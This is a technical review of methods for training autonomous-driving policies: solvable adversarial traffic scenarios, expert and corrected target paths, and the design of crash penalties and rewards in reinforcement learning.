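Mei and colleagues' method, AlignADV, adds a constraint to the inner problem. The generator looks for a scene φ that minimises J(π, φ) for the current policy π, subject to

max over all policies π′ of J(π′, φ) ≥ δ.

The scene should be as bad as possible for the current policy, provided that some policy could get through it with an acceptable score δ.

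The researchers can't test a scene with every possible policy, so they count it as solvable if one rule-based expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. The expert has the exact future positions of all other vehicles and predicts its own motion several steps ahead. If it is about to hit something in front or to the side, it brakes as hard as it can. If a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear, it accelerates.

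This label can be wrong in two ways. The expert keeps following its lane, so a scene that a driver could survive only by swerving counts as unsolvable. The expert can also start braking before any sensor could detect a threat, so a real car may not be able to survive some scenes labeled solvable.

The generator starts as the same kind of motion forecaster that CAT uses. For each recorded scene it proposes 32 paths for the opposing vehicle, and the expert drives against every one. The researchers then pair a path w that the expert survived with a path l that it did not, and apply direct preference optimization, a technique from language-model training. It reduces the loss

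−log σ( β [ log G(w)/G₀(w) − log G(l)/G₀(l) ] ),

where G is the probability that the generator now gives to a path, G₀ is the probability that it gave before this training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β scales the comparison. The loss falls when the survivable path gains probability relative to the fatal one. If the expert crashes in all 32 cases, the researchers prefer the path that lets it get further.

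Unsolvable cases fell from 606 to 20 out of roughly 15,000, which raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The scenes still came just as close to collision, with a mean minimum time to collision of 0.582 seconds before and 0.577 seconds after, and the variety of paths hardly changed. With 0.58 seconds left, a car closing at 8 m/s can still match speeds by braking immediately at about 7 m/s². The same expert both trained the generator and judged the result, so a different expert might find more than 20 unsolvable cases.

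#### Sampling by predicted failure

AlignADV also chooses which scenes the policy should practise next. Running the policy through the whole library after every update would be too slow, so a second network predicts the results. One of its inputs is a "behavioural fingerprint", which records the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 standard traffic states. The other inputs describe what the current policy would do at key moments from an earlier run of the scene, and several value networks' estimates of how good those actions are.

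If the predicted chance of success is p, the scene gets a weight of 1 − p. A scene with p = 0.2 therefore comes up eight times as often as one with p = 0.9. The researchers update the weights every 25,000 training steps. They also raise the chance of generating a new attack from zero at the start to 90% halfway through training.

The predictor was right in 73% of cases. In the 10% of cases where it was most confident that the policy would fail, the policy failed 88.5% of the time. This sampling depends heavily on the solvability filter, because the success probability p of an impossible scene would stay near zero, so the scene would keep the highest weight.

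#### Results of AlignADV

The policies were trained on 382 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and tested on 98 others, in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator. They received the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly rather than through cameras. All the figures are percentages.

| Training scenes and how the program chose them | Crashes, normal traffic | Route completion, normal | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completion, adversarial |
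|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered logs, at random | 18.65 | 73.69 | 40.31 | 65.77 |
| CAT attacks, at random | 15.95 | 75.73 | 35.77 | 67.68 |
| Solvable attacks, at random | 14.79 | 77.84 | 33.27 | 70.10 |
| Solvable attacks, by fixed difficulty score | 14.70 | 74.47 | 35.50 | 66.21 |
| Solvable attacks, by past results | 14.85 | 77.13 | 34.97 | 69.22 |
| Solvable attacks, by predicted failure (full AlignADV) | 11.80 | 79.30 | 31.37 | 71.66 |

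The full method crashed about a quarter less often than CAT in normal traffic and completed more of its routes, so its lower crash rate did not come from timid driving. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from making the scenarios solvable. Switching from CAT's attacks to solvable ones cut crashes in normal traffic by only 1.2 points, while results varied by up to 2.6 points between training runs. The 2.5-point gain in adversarial traffic is somewhat more convincing.

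Choosing scenes by predicted failure added another 3 points in normal traffic. The two simpler ways of favouring hard scenes did no better than random choice in normal traffic and worse in adversarial traffic. A difficulty score set in advance soon goes out of date as the policy improves, which may explain these results.

AlignADV needed 564,274 training steps to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%, 40.6% fewer than the 950,002 CAT needed. In adversarial traffic, where the threshold was 36%, it needed 30.9% fewer steps. These counts cover the policy's own training but appear to leave out the work of labelling the paths and training the predictor, which required runs by policies saved at many stages of learning. A developer who trains only one policy may therefore save much less.

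The finished policy still crashed in about one in eight ordinary nine-second scenes, so the experiment can compare training methods but is not evidence that the policy drives safely.

### Do other generators improve the policy?

COSTER builds scenarios backwards from a crash. It looks for the moment when the speeds of vehicles around the ego vehicle are hardest to predict, assuming that such moments offer the most ways to collide. It then places a new car in contact with the ego vehicle, where a car could plausibly be, and uses a learned model to reconstruct how that car got there.

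Kim and Choi compared it with CAT and two other generators, Adv-BMT and SEAL. Adv-BMT also works backwards from a crash but places the new car at random. SEAL uses learned driving skills to change how existing vehicles behave. Each policy trained on 1,000 scenes, and a control group trained on 1,000 unmodified logs. The hard test scenes were the riskiest fifth of real recordings, as ranked by an independent score, so no policy had the advantage of being tested on scenes from its own generator. The figures are again percentages.

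| Training scenes | Attackers that leave the road | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, hard scenes | Hard scenes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified logs | – | 17 | 32 | 30 |
| CAT | 12.3 | 18 | 33 | 29 |
| SEAL | 19.1 | 16 | 27 | 35 |
| Adv-BMT | 62.3 | 20 | 38 | 26 |
| COSTER, one path per crash | 10.2 | 15 | 24 | 38 |
| COSTER, five paths per crash | 10.2 | 15 | 22 | 41 |

Adv-BMT produced a collision in every scene it generated, but the policy trained on those scenes drove worse than the control policy, which trained without attackers. Adv-BMT's attackers crossed the edge of the road in 62% of cases, and learning to avoid cars that come from the pavement teaches a policy little about traffic. COSTER also produced a collision every time, but its attackers were far more plausible, and training on its scenes cut collisions in hard scenes by about a third. Road departures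 barely changed, at 30% compared with 32% for the control policy.

Kim and Choi did not test whether their scenes were solvable. Many probably were, because the collision is certain only if the ego vehicle repeats its recorded motion. The comparison therefore suggests that realism matters, but it does not separate the effect of realism from that of solvability.

CAT had no effect here, but Mei and colleagues found that it cut crashes in normal traffic by 2.7 points. Kim and Choi appear to have used a fixed set of CAT scenes, whereas the original method keeps adapting its attacks to the policy. Much of its benefit may come from this adaptation.

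Ruan and colleagues' ScenePilot uses physics instead of an expert to judge whether a crash can be avoided. For every moment of a scene, it calculates whether the cars could stop in time if they braked instantly and at full strength. If they could not, it checks whether the ego vehicle has time to move aside. For example, a car accelerating sideways at 4 m/s² moves two metres in one second, roughly its own width. The attacker normally trains to increase the risk of a crash, but when a crash is about to become physically unavoidable, it trains to restore an escape instead.

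After further training on these scenes, a policy's collision rate on held-out routes fell from 85.4% to 7.2%. Training on scenes from ChatScene, a rival generator, lowered it to 13.4%. But the policy was very simple. Its only inputs were the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turn, and whether a vehicle was in front. The researchers also trained it separately for each of the eight situations. ScenePilot's lead came mostly from lane changes and unprotected left turns, while ChatScene did better with obstacles in the road. The experiment had no control group with the same amount of extra training on ordinary scenes.

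An attacker can also be too strong even when its scenes are realistic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, an attacker that keeps learning as the policy improves. It selects each path with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), where J is the policy's estimated reward against that path. When τ is close to zero, ADV-0 always picks the worst case, and when τ is large, it picks almost at random. Training with a moderate τ of 0.1 produced the best policies, and always choosing the worst case produced weaker ones.

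Averaged over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, policies crashed in 24.0% of runs after training with ADV-0, 27.9% with CAT and 32.0% with unaltered logs. The benefit also appeared in particularly risky scenes from real recordings. With traffic that reacted to the ego vehicle, near misses occurred in 63% of runs after ADV-0 training and in 90% after training on unaltered logs. ADV-0 and AlignADV come from overlapping teams, so their favourable results for CAT are not fully independent of each other.

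### Checks before a scenario enters training

These experiments suggest five checks, with the cheapest first:

1. The starting positions are valid. Wu and colleagues reject a scene if the inserted car starts or ends off the road, overlaps another vehicle, or hits the ego vehicle within the first second, which would leave no time to respond.
2. The other road users move as real ones could. They stay on the road and within the limits of their tyres, and a model of ordinary traffic gives their paths a reasonable probability.
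3. An escape exists. ScenePilot's calculation allows for steering but assumes instant reactions, while AlignADV's expert drives the whole scene but never swerves, so it makes sense to use both. The developer should also start the clock only when the hazard becomes visible to the car's sensors and allow a realistic delay before the response.
4. The ego vehicle's driving decides the outcome. Wu and colleagues blame the ego vehicle only if its front edge hits something while it is moving faster than 0.5 m/s. By that rule it was at fault in only about a tenth of the collisions from SceneControl, a generator that simply places the attacker nearby. The rest can teach a policy the same false lesson about braking as the replayed traffic in Waymo's simulator.
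5. The current policy fails or has a narrow escape. This check needs repeating during training, since scenes become easier as the policy improves. If the policy fails every time in a scene that the expert survives, trial and error may never find the escape, and the policy will need to see the right response.

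## Showing the policy the right response

A policy that learns by imitation needs a path treated as correct for every training scene, because its loss measures how far its plan is from that path. In an ordinary recording, this is the path the driver took over the next few seconds. A generated hazard has no such path. For example, if a program inserts a car that cuts in, the recording still shows the driver continuing at full speed in what was an empty lane, and a policy that copies the driver will hit the inserted car.

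Developers have used six kinds of answer.

| Answer | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logged path | The recording, unchanged | Ignores the inserted hazard |
| Human takeover | A driver who corrected the policy on the road | Often comes late |
| Recovery path | A human path that leads back to the recorded route | Covers the policy's own drift, not an attack |
| Always braking | A fixed rule | Cannot avoid an oncoming car |
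| Expert planner | A program with exact knowledge of the scene | May react to things the policy cannot see |
| Solved escape | A search for a safe path through one particular scene | Relies on knowing the attacker's path in advance |

Correcting late or badly informed example responses has clearly helped. Choosing between sensible responses to the same staged hazard made a modest difference, and the choice of scenes mattered more.

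### Corrections by human drivers

When a driver takes over from a policy on the road, the car records the policy's mistake and the driver's correction, which tends to come late. If the driver waits two seconds for the policy to react to a cut-in and then brakes hard, a policy that copies the whole recording learns to wait and then brake hard. Drivers also sometimes take over when the policy's plan was fine.

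*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 takeovers from cars in three Chinese cities. The researchers moved each driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and added random variations of the policy's own plans. A second network scored these candidates. It had learned to favour paths close to good human driving and to mark down the recorded path in the seconds before a takeover. The researchers replaced the recorded path only in the last six seconds before a takeover, and only if another candidate scored clearly higher. This changed about a third of the paths in that window.

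The researchers tested the policies in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original policy got through 70.9% without a collision or other failure. Copying the recordings raised this to 75.3%, and the revised answers raised it to 81.6%. In the roughly 245 cut-ins, copying the recordings lowered success from 86.9% to 84.9%, while the revised answers raised it to 92.7%. Timing seems to explain much of the gain, since overall success was only 75.9% when the researchers moved corrections by at most 1.5 seconds.

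Because some of the shifted paths ran off the road on tight bends, the method needs other candidate paths and a way to choose between them. Other traffic in the test replayed its recorded motion, so the result does not show how other drivers would respond to earlier braking.

An expert program can also take over from a policy in simulation. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) does this with a policy that plans a path and describes the scene in words. The paper adds written warnings for the moments before the takeover.

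### Recovery paths and expert planners

A recovery path shows the policy the right response when the ego vehicle has drifted off course by itself. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) produced such responses from about 100,000 recorded scenes. They moved the ego vehicle up to two metres sideways and up to 20 metres forwards or back, let rule-based traffic react, and rendered the camera images.

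The researchers then tried two ways of continuing from the new position. To find a recovery path, a program searched 103,288 recorded human paths for the one that best led back to where the original driver had ended up. The other path came from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given the exact position of everything in the scene. After discarding paths that caused collisions, broke traffic rules or made too little progress, the researchers had 147,000 scenes with recovery paths and 237,000 with planner paths.

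The table gives scores out of 100 on navhard, a benchmark of 244 difficult recorded scenes and 4,164 simulated follow-ups. The score combines collisions, road rules, progress and comfort.

| Planner | Real data only | With recovery paths | With expert planner | With rewards instead of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF (outputs one path) | 24.4 | 29.8 | 30.2 | – |
| DiffusionDrive (refines several paths) | 27.5 | 30.4 | 32.6 | – |
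| GTRS-Dense, smaller (scores a fixed list of paths) | 38.3 | 43.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger | 41.9 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 48.0 |

The expert planner's answers did better than recovery paths in every comparison, partly because there were more of them. The benefit of recovery paths also levelled off sooner as Tian and colleagues added scenes. A recovery path always leads back to the same human route, so more scenes add little variety.

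LTF's score began to fall once it had more simulated scenes than real ones, because the same recorded scene now came with several valid responses. A planner that can output only one path tends to average them. If one response swerves left around an obstacle and another swerves right, the average path runs straight into it.

GTRS-Dense did slightly better when the simulated scenes included no response to copy. It chooses from a list of 16,384 paths, so a program can score many of them and the planner can learn those scores. It still needed human responses for ordinary driving. When it was trained on real data alone, removing them lowered the larger version's test score from 41.9 to 38.8.

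Like World Engine, SimScale trained on rendered images. The second part of navhard also uses rendered images, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with them. On 12,146 ordinary recorded scenes with real images, the best version of each planner gained between 0.8 and 2.9 points.

An expert's response can be wrong for the policy if it depends on information the policy lacks. For example, an expert program that knows about a pedestrian behind a parked van will brake before the pedestrian appears. The policy's cameras show only the van, so the policy has to learn to brake for no visible reason. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) removed such advantages from an expert in the CARLA simulator. The modified expert ignored road users that the policy's cameras could not show, slowed down in darkness and heavy rain, and left more room for oncoming cars at junctions.

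The expert drove about as well as before, but a policy trained on its driving improved from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about two kilometres. On Bench2Drive's much shorter routes, the gain was only 1.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues kept the policy's design and the amount of data the same, so this is good evidence that the response shown to a policy must depend on things the policy can sense.

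### Solving an escape for each attack

Seyam and colleagues combined a computed escape manoeuvre with attacks aimed at one particular planner. They started from the observation that planners usually detect the vehicle they hit. SparseDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.8% of its NeuroNCAP collisions, and DiffusionDrive in 95.9%. A vehicle counted as detected if the planner located it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. With a threshold of 30% or 70% instead, the figures ranged from 89% to 98%. DiffusionDrive detected vehicles coming from the side best of all, but still hit them in half of the runs.

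The fault therefore lay mostly in planning, though this test does not separate a bad choice of path from a wrong prediction of where the detected vehicle was going. The researchers therefore left perception unchanged and retrained only layers in the planning head, the part of the network that turns perceived features into a path.

#### A copy of the planner that needs no images

To find an attack efficiently, a program must work out how a small change in the attacker's steering would affect the planner's path. This takes a lot of computing time when the planner uses cameras. Rendering one 5.4-second clip takes about 1.4 GPU-hours, and a search with the real planner would need about 60 clips per attack, or roughly 4,300 GPU-hours for 50 scenes.

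Seyam and colleagues avoided this by building a copy of the planner that receives an exact description of the scene instead of images:

π̂(b) = h(A(b)).

Here b lists the road users, lanes and the ego vehicle's own state, h is the real planner's own planning head with its weights frozen, and A is a small network that translates b into the features that h expects. Only A needs training, with the loss

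‖A(b) − c‖² + 0.1 ‖π̂(b) − τ‖²,

where c is the set of features that the real planner computed from its cameras and τ is the path it planned. The copy thus has to match the planner's internal features as well as its output. Every step in it is differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a change in the input alters the path.

The copy is useful but far from exact. When it predicted a collision on ordinary recordings, the real planner's path also led to one 60% of the time for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive, compared with about 1.5% across all samples. It missed 43% of SparseDrive's collisions and 46% of DiffusionDrive's, so the search probably overlooks many weaknesses.

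#### Finding the attack and the escape

An attack consists of an acceleration and a steering angle at each time step for one vehicle, the attacker. The program adjusts these so that the attacker reaches a point on the ego vehicle's predicted path at the same time as the ego vehicle. Penalties keep the attacker on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits of motion. The copy of the planner replans during the attack, so the program targets the path this planner would actually take.

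Repeating such a search tends to produce the same attack. The researchers therefore used MAP-Elites, which divides possible solutions into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. The 5 × 5 grid sorted attacks by their angle of approach and the time gap at contact. From each recorded scene, they kept the attack that came closest to the ego vehicle.

A second search holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for a way out. Its grid runs from braking to accelerating and from left to right, so it can find several different escapes. An escape must stay on the road, avoid everyone else, be physically possible and still follow the route. The escape with the most room becomes the training answer. If no path clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay, the program rejects the scene, as it did for 15% of attacks. Four metres is more than the width of most lanes, so some of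 the rejected scenes probably had a narrower escape.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) used its generator, STRIVE, to search for a way to avoid each crash, and found none in 13–18% of cases. It discarded those scenes but did not train a planner to follow the escapes it found. *SafeMVDrive* (2025) converts simulated collisions into near misses because video generators render collisions poorly.

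The solver has the attacker's whole future path, which is some of the unfair knowledge that Nguyen and colleagues warn about. A fixed one-second delay does not guarantee that the attack is visible when the escape begins.

#### Fine-tuning on 50 scenes

The researchers used a model called MagicDriveV2 to render 50 scenes for each planner as six-camera video. The unmodified SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. The scenes without a collision were still useful because the computed escape left more room than the planner needed to avoid one.

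Each generated scene appeared eight times in the training set, so that these scenes made up 13.6% of it. The rest was ordinary driving from nuScenes, a public dataset. The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner and the rendering about 70.

### Results and the three baselines

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) tests the ego vehicle in scenarios where it will crash in about four seconds if it keeps its speed and steering. The other vehicle is stationary in the lane, oncoming in the same lane, or crossing from the side. The test removes all other moving traffic.

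Seyam and colleagues compared their scenes with three other kinds of training data, each limited to 50 scenes and rendered by the same model. All figures are collision rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs except those for the unmodified planners. The last column shows results from Challenger, an open-loop test in which attackers pass close to the ego vehicle's recorded path.

| Training scenes | Answer | SparseDrive, closed loop | DiffusionDrive, closed loop | DiffusionDrive, open loop |
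|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.0 | 37.5 | 1.67 |
| Ego vehicle displaced, no attacker | Recovery path | 23.8 | 34.7 | 0.86 |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | Expert planner | 17.9 | 34.3 | 0.78 |
| Close passes aimed at no planner | Logged path | 19.1 | 38.8 | 0.63 |
| Attacks on the planner itself | Solved escape | 12.2 | 19.2 | 1.02 |

The close passes are the most informative baseline. They contain real danger, but the response the policy is trained to copy is to carry on as if the other car were not there, which is survivable only because the attackers never quite touch the recorded path. Training on these scenes did not help DiffusionDrive in closed loop, where its crash rate was 38.8%, about the same as before.

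SparseDrive, however, improved on the same data, from 28.0% to 19.1%. Dangerous scenes can therefore help in training even when the logged path doesn't react to the danger, though they don't always. These scenes also differ from the others in more than the paths the policy learns from, so we can't tell how much of DiffusionDrive's failure the logged path caused.

The recovery baseline is a weak test of SimScale's approach because it used only 50 scenes, whereas SimScale used 147,000. The scripted scenes also included no cars coming from the side, and the targeted attacks helped most with side collisions. NeuroNCAP gives 5 points for avoiding a collision and up to 4 for reducing the impact speed. On side scenarios, DiffusionDrive's score rose from 2.8 to 4.4 with targeted attacks but only to 3.1 with scripted scenes. For SparseDrive against oncoming cars, the scripted scenes and the close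 passes both did slightly better than the targeted attacks.

The open-loop column gives almost the opposite ranking. Close passes with the logged path were the best dataset for DiffusionDrive in open loop and the worst in closed loop, so a developer who relied on the open-loop test would have picked the one dataset that gave DiffusionDrive no protection. Challenger treats the recorded path as correct even though the recorded driver did not react to the attacker, so a planner that has learned to keep its distance is marked down for leaving that path. Challenger also uses the same video model as the training scenes.

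Ordinary driving changed little on the available measures. Collision rates on nuScenes stayed below 0.1%, and the average distance from the human path grew by at most 6 centimetres. Both are open-loop measures, so they would not show whether the planner now brakes unnecessarily.

### How much the answer itself matters

Seyam and colleagues also trained DiffusionDrive on the same scripted scenes with three different target responses, to isolate the effect of the response. The model collided in 34.3% of runs after training on the expert planner's path, 33.1% after training on always braking and 30.8% after training on the solved escape.

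The solved escape did slightly better, but repeated training runs of DiffusionDrive elsewhere in the study varied by 1.5 to 4.6 points, so three runs per answer are too few to rank the answers. Keeping the solved escape and replacing the scripted scenes with targeted attacks lowered the rate from 30.8% to 19.2%, a much larger change than the difference between answers.

Always braking probably looks better in NeuroNCAP than it would in real traffic, because no one is behind the ego vehicle and progress doesn't count toward the score. But Ljungbergh and colleagues point out that braking cannot prevent a crash with an oncoming car in the same lane. It only reduces the impact, so the driver has to steer to avoid the crash.

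### Scenes made for one planner

Each planner learned most from scenes designed to attack it. SparseDrive collided in 12.2% of runs after training on its own scenes and 15.7% after training on DiffusionDrive's. The difference was much larger for DiffusionDrive, which collided in 19.2% of runs after training on its own scenes and 30.8% after training on SparseDrive's. Every training run that used a planner's own scenes scored higher than every training run that used the other planner's.

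Seyam and colleagues conclude that safety-critical training data are specific to the planner. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included oncoming cars and cars braking in front. This suggests a simpler explanation, that DiffusionDrive mainly needed practice with cut-ins. If so, an untargeted training set with plenty of cut-ins might have worked nearly as well, but they did not test this.

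Tian and colleagues call their simulated data "model-agnostic" because it improved every planner they tried, including DiffusionDrive. This is compatible with Seyam's results, in which shared scenes also helped both planners, though less than each planner's own scenes did. It makes sense for a developer limited to 50 scenes to look for the planner's own failures, as World Engine does in recorded traffic.

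The evidence covers two planners in one closed-loop simulator. Each scene has a single attacking vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. Oncoming cars remained the hardest case after training.

### Why a second planner gained so little

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) tried a similar approach with attacks that did not target a particular planner. They reconstructed nuScenes recordings and picked a point on the ego vehicle's recorded path. They then used Hybrid A*, a search method that finds paths a car can physically follow, to bring another vehicle to that point just as the ego vehicle would arrive. If no moving attack was possible, the other vehicle could block the path while stationary.

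The recorded path now leads to a crash, so the researchers replaced it. In some scenes, Hybrid A* found a swerve that begins about 25 metres before the conflict and later rejoins the route. In others, the ego vehicle brakes in its lane. Moving oncoming cars always require a swerve, so the researchers rejected those scenes if they couldn't find one.

SparseDrive and an older planner, UniAD, were trained on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. The table gives collision rates on NeuroNCAP as percentages, based on 2,000 runs per version.

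| Planner | Oncoming | Stationary | Side | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, trained | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |
| SparseDrive, original | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive, extra paths, no training | 74.0 | 61.0 | 36.0 | 57.0 |
| SparseDrive, extra paths and training | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 28.2 |

SparseDrive's collisions fell by nearly half, while UniAD barely improved. The open-loop results showed the reverse: on 20 held-out scenarios, UniAD's average distance from the correct path after three seconds fell from 16.8 metres to 2.0, while SparseDrive's grew from 2.0 to 2.4.

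Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the planners represent their options. SparseDrive builds its plans from 18 stored typical paths, and the researchers added nine from the escapes. UniAD received no extra paths, so it had to learn evasive driving only through changes to its weights. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they did not train SparseDrive without the extra paths.

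Other evidence is mixed. As researchers added varied answers in SimScale, DiffusionDrive, which considers several paths, kept improving, while LTF, which outputs only one, began to get worse. But Seyam and colleagues more than halved SparseDrive's collisions by retraining its planning head, and they don't mention adding extra paths, so adding them may not be essential.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven. SparseDrive's closed-loop results peaked after two rounds of training and then got worse, and the researchers reported the version from that peak. Because they chose it by its closed-loop results, the final figure is probably better than an independent test would show. Training also made SparseDrive follow the human path less closely in ordinary driving, increasing its distance from that path after three seconds from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

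Comparisons between studies reveal little because reported baselines differ widely, even for the same planner. Seyam and colleagues found that the released SparseDrive planner collided in 28.0% of NeuroNCAP runs, while Theocharous and colleagues found 52.7%. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports 93.9% without a final step that adjusts the planned path. Adding that step alone lowered UniAD's rate from 88.6% to 68.7%. *SparseDrive* (2024) describes its own safety step, which re-scores candidate paths according to predicted collisions, and different handling of such steps may explain part of the gap. A planner that collides in 28% of runs could therefore be the baseline in one study and the improved version in another.

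## Setting the rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning trains a driving policy with a reward instead of a correct path for every scene. How many points the policy gains for progress and loses for a crash determines how much crash risk is worth taking. Researchers have often set these amounts badly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, evaluated nine published rewards, and under seven of them a drive that ended in a crash earned more than leaving the car parked.

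### How a crash becomes a training signal

At every step the simulator awards points r. Training judges an action by its return, the sum of the points that follow it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later points count for less. An action becomes more likely if its return is above the average for that situation. A crash penalty therefore counts against the late braking that led to the crash as well as the last action before impact.

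The discount factor, γ, determines how much a collision penalty affects the decisions made before the collision. In the cut-in example from the start, the cars collide 2.5 seconds after the other car moves over. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 points counts for 78 at the moment of the cut-in. With γ = 0.9 it counts for only 7, so the penalty does little to teach the policy to brake early. Most of the papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail used 0.99, but one used 0.9 with ten steps a second.

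### Penalties for crashes and near misses

The simplest safety reward subtracts a fixed number of points for a collision and none otherwise, even for a near miss. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found it in many driving papers and pointed out that it penalizes a minor bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers vary the penalty by what the car hits, for example 100 points for a vehicle or pedestrian and 50 for a tree or pole.

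A second option scales the penalty with speed:

r = −x(v² + 0.5),

where v is the ego vehicle's speed at impact in metres per second and x sets the scale. A crash at 10 m/s costs 100.5x and one at 2 m/s costs 4.5x, so a policy that can no longer avoid a crash still gains by braking. But the formula ignores the other vehicle's speed. Two cars that touch lightly on a motorway at 30 m/s incur a far larger penalty than a car that meets an oncoming lorry head-on at 10 m/s.

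The third option deducts points before any contact, whenever the time to collision (TTC) falls below a threshold. The penalty can be constant or grow as 1/TTC. With a 3-second threshold and a 1/TTC penalty, the policy in the cut-in example loses 0.4 points per step at a TTC of 2.5 seconds and 2 points per step at 0.5 seconds. The policy gets a signal from every close encounter, which helps when crashes are rare. However, because the penalties add up over time, ten steps at 2.5 seconds deduct as many points as two steps at 0.5 seconds, although the second situation is much more dangerous. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a graded penalty with a collision penalty that depends on severity and on who was hit.

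### The audit by Knox and colleagues

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total points the reward function would give to three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, it drives well until it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the fewest points to staying parked, although almost anyone would rank the crash last.

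In one of the seven, for example, the car earned almost 5 points every tenth of a second while it drove at 5 m/s, and lost 10 points for a crash. About two-tenths of a second of driving therefore offset the penalty for a crash, while a parked car slowly lost points for wasting time.

For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated a break-even point, the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and nothing for staying parked. A successful 10 km trip earns 10 points, and a crash halfway leaves 5 − C, where C is the crash penalty. If a share p of trips succeeds, driving and parking score the same when

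10p + (1 − p)(5 − C) = 0, which gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10.

This ratio is the number of successful trips per crash. Each successful trip covers 10 km and the trip with the crash covers 5, so the distance per crash at break-even is

10 × (C − 5)/10 + 5 = C kilometres.

With C = 100, driving outscores parking as long as the policy crashes less than once every 100 km. With C = 3, even a policy that crashed on every trip would outscore a parked car, because the crash trip still earns 2 points. For driving to outscore parking only when the policy crashes less often than the American rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, the penalty would have to be 829,000 points, on a trip worth 10.

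Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 scored higher by driving than by parking. That reward had a large crash penalty, but it also deducted 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so a parked car lost 120 points over its two-minute run. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is rough, because Knox and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the teenage crash rate by 37, and it covers only crashes reported to the police. One of the nine rewards was also meant for a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 is too large for these details to explain.

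The break-even point does not predict how often a trained policy will crash. Even with C = 3, a completed trip earns 10 points and a crash halfway earns only 2, so training still favours avoiding crashes when doing so doesn't reduce progress. The penalty matters when safety and progress conflict. With C = 100, an action that gains one point is worth taking if it adds less than about a 1% chance of a crash.

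#### Rewards for how to drive

Knox and colleagues also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a style of driving as well as its outcome, a practice called reward shaping. Shaping speeds up learning because the policy receives points more often, but it can discourage the right response to danger. For example, one reward deducted points for every lane change, even one that gave an erratic driver more room. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the situations in which the team watched the policy drive.

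One proposed alternative is to express every outcome in money, so that nobody has to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre of travel were worth $1 more than it cost, a policy that caused one death every 11.6 million km would score the same as staying parked. That death rate is about 14 times the human rate of roughly one fatal event per 100 million miles (160 million km), so a designer who wants to match human drivers would still need a separate safety standard.

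### Rewards since the audit

Nobody seems to have repeated the scoring for a large set of newer rewards. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the rewards they reviewed still added up their terms, and that the checks by Knox and colleagues were the only published method for validating a reward. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) still lists combining safety, comfort, efficiency and rules into one number as a source of biased training.

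The same calculation can be repeated for the reward in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), which gives a policy 1 point for each per cent of its route completed, reduces these points for faults such as speeding, and ends the run at a collision with a further penalty of 1 point. A policy that crashes halfway can therefore keep up to 49 points, while a parked car gets none, so this reward fails the same test as the seven older ones. Only a crash in the first 1% of the route would score worse than parking.

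Yet the CaRL policy hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, an earlier policy with a more complicated reward. CaRL also had about 30 times as much training, so the difference is not due to the reward alone. Most of the penalty for a crash comes from losing the points for the rest of the route. The policy loses 91 points in total if it crashes a tenth of the way along the route, but only 11 if it crashes nine-tenths of the way along.

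*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a hand-set collision penalty large enough to dominate every other reward term. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) keeps a weighted sum but, like GIGAFLOW, varies the weights between simulated drivers, so the developer has to choose the final weights after training.

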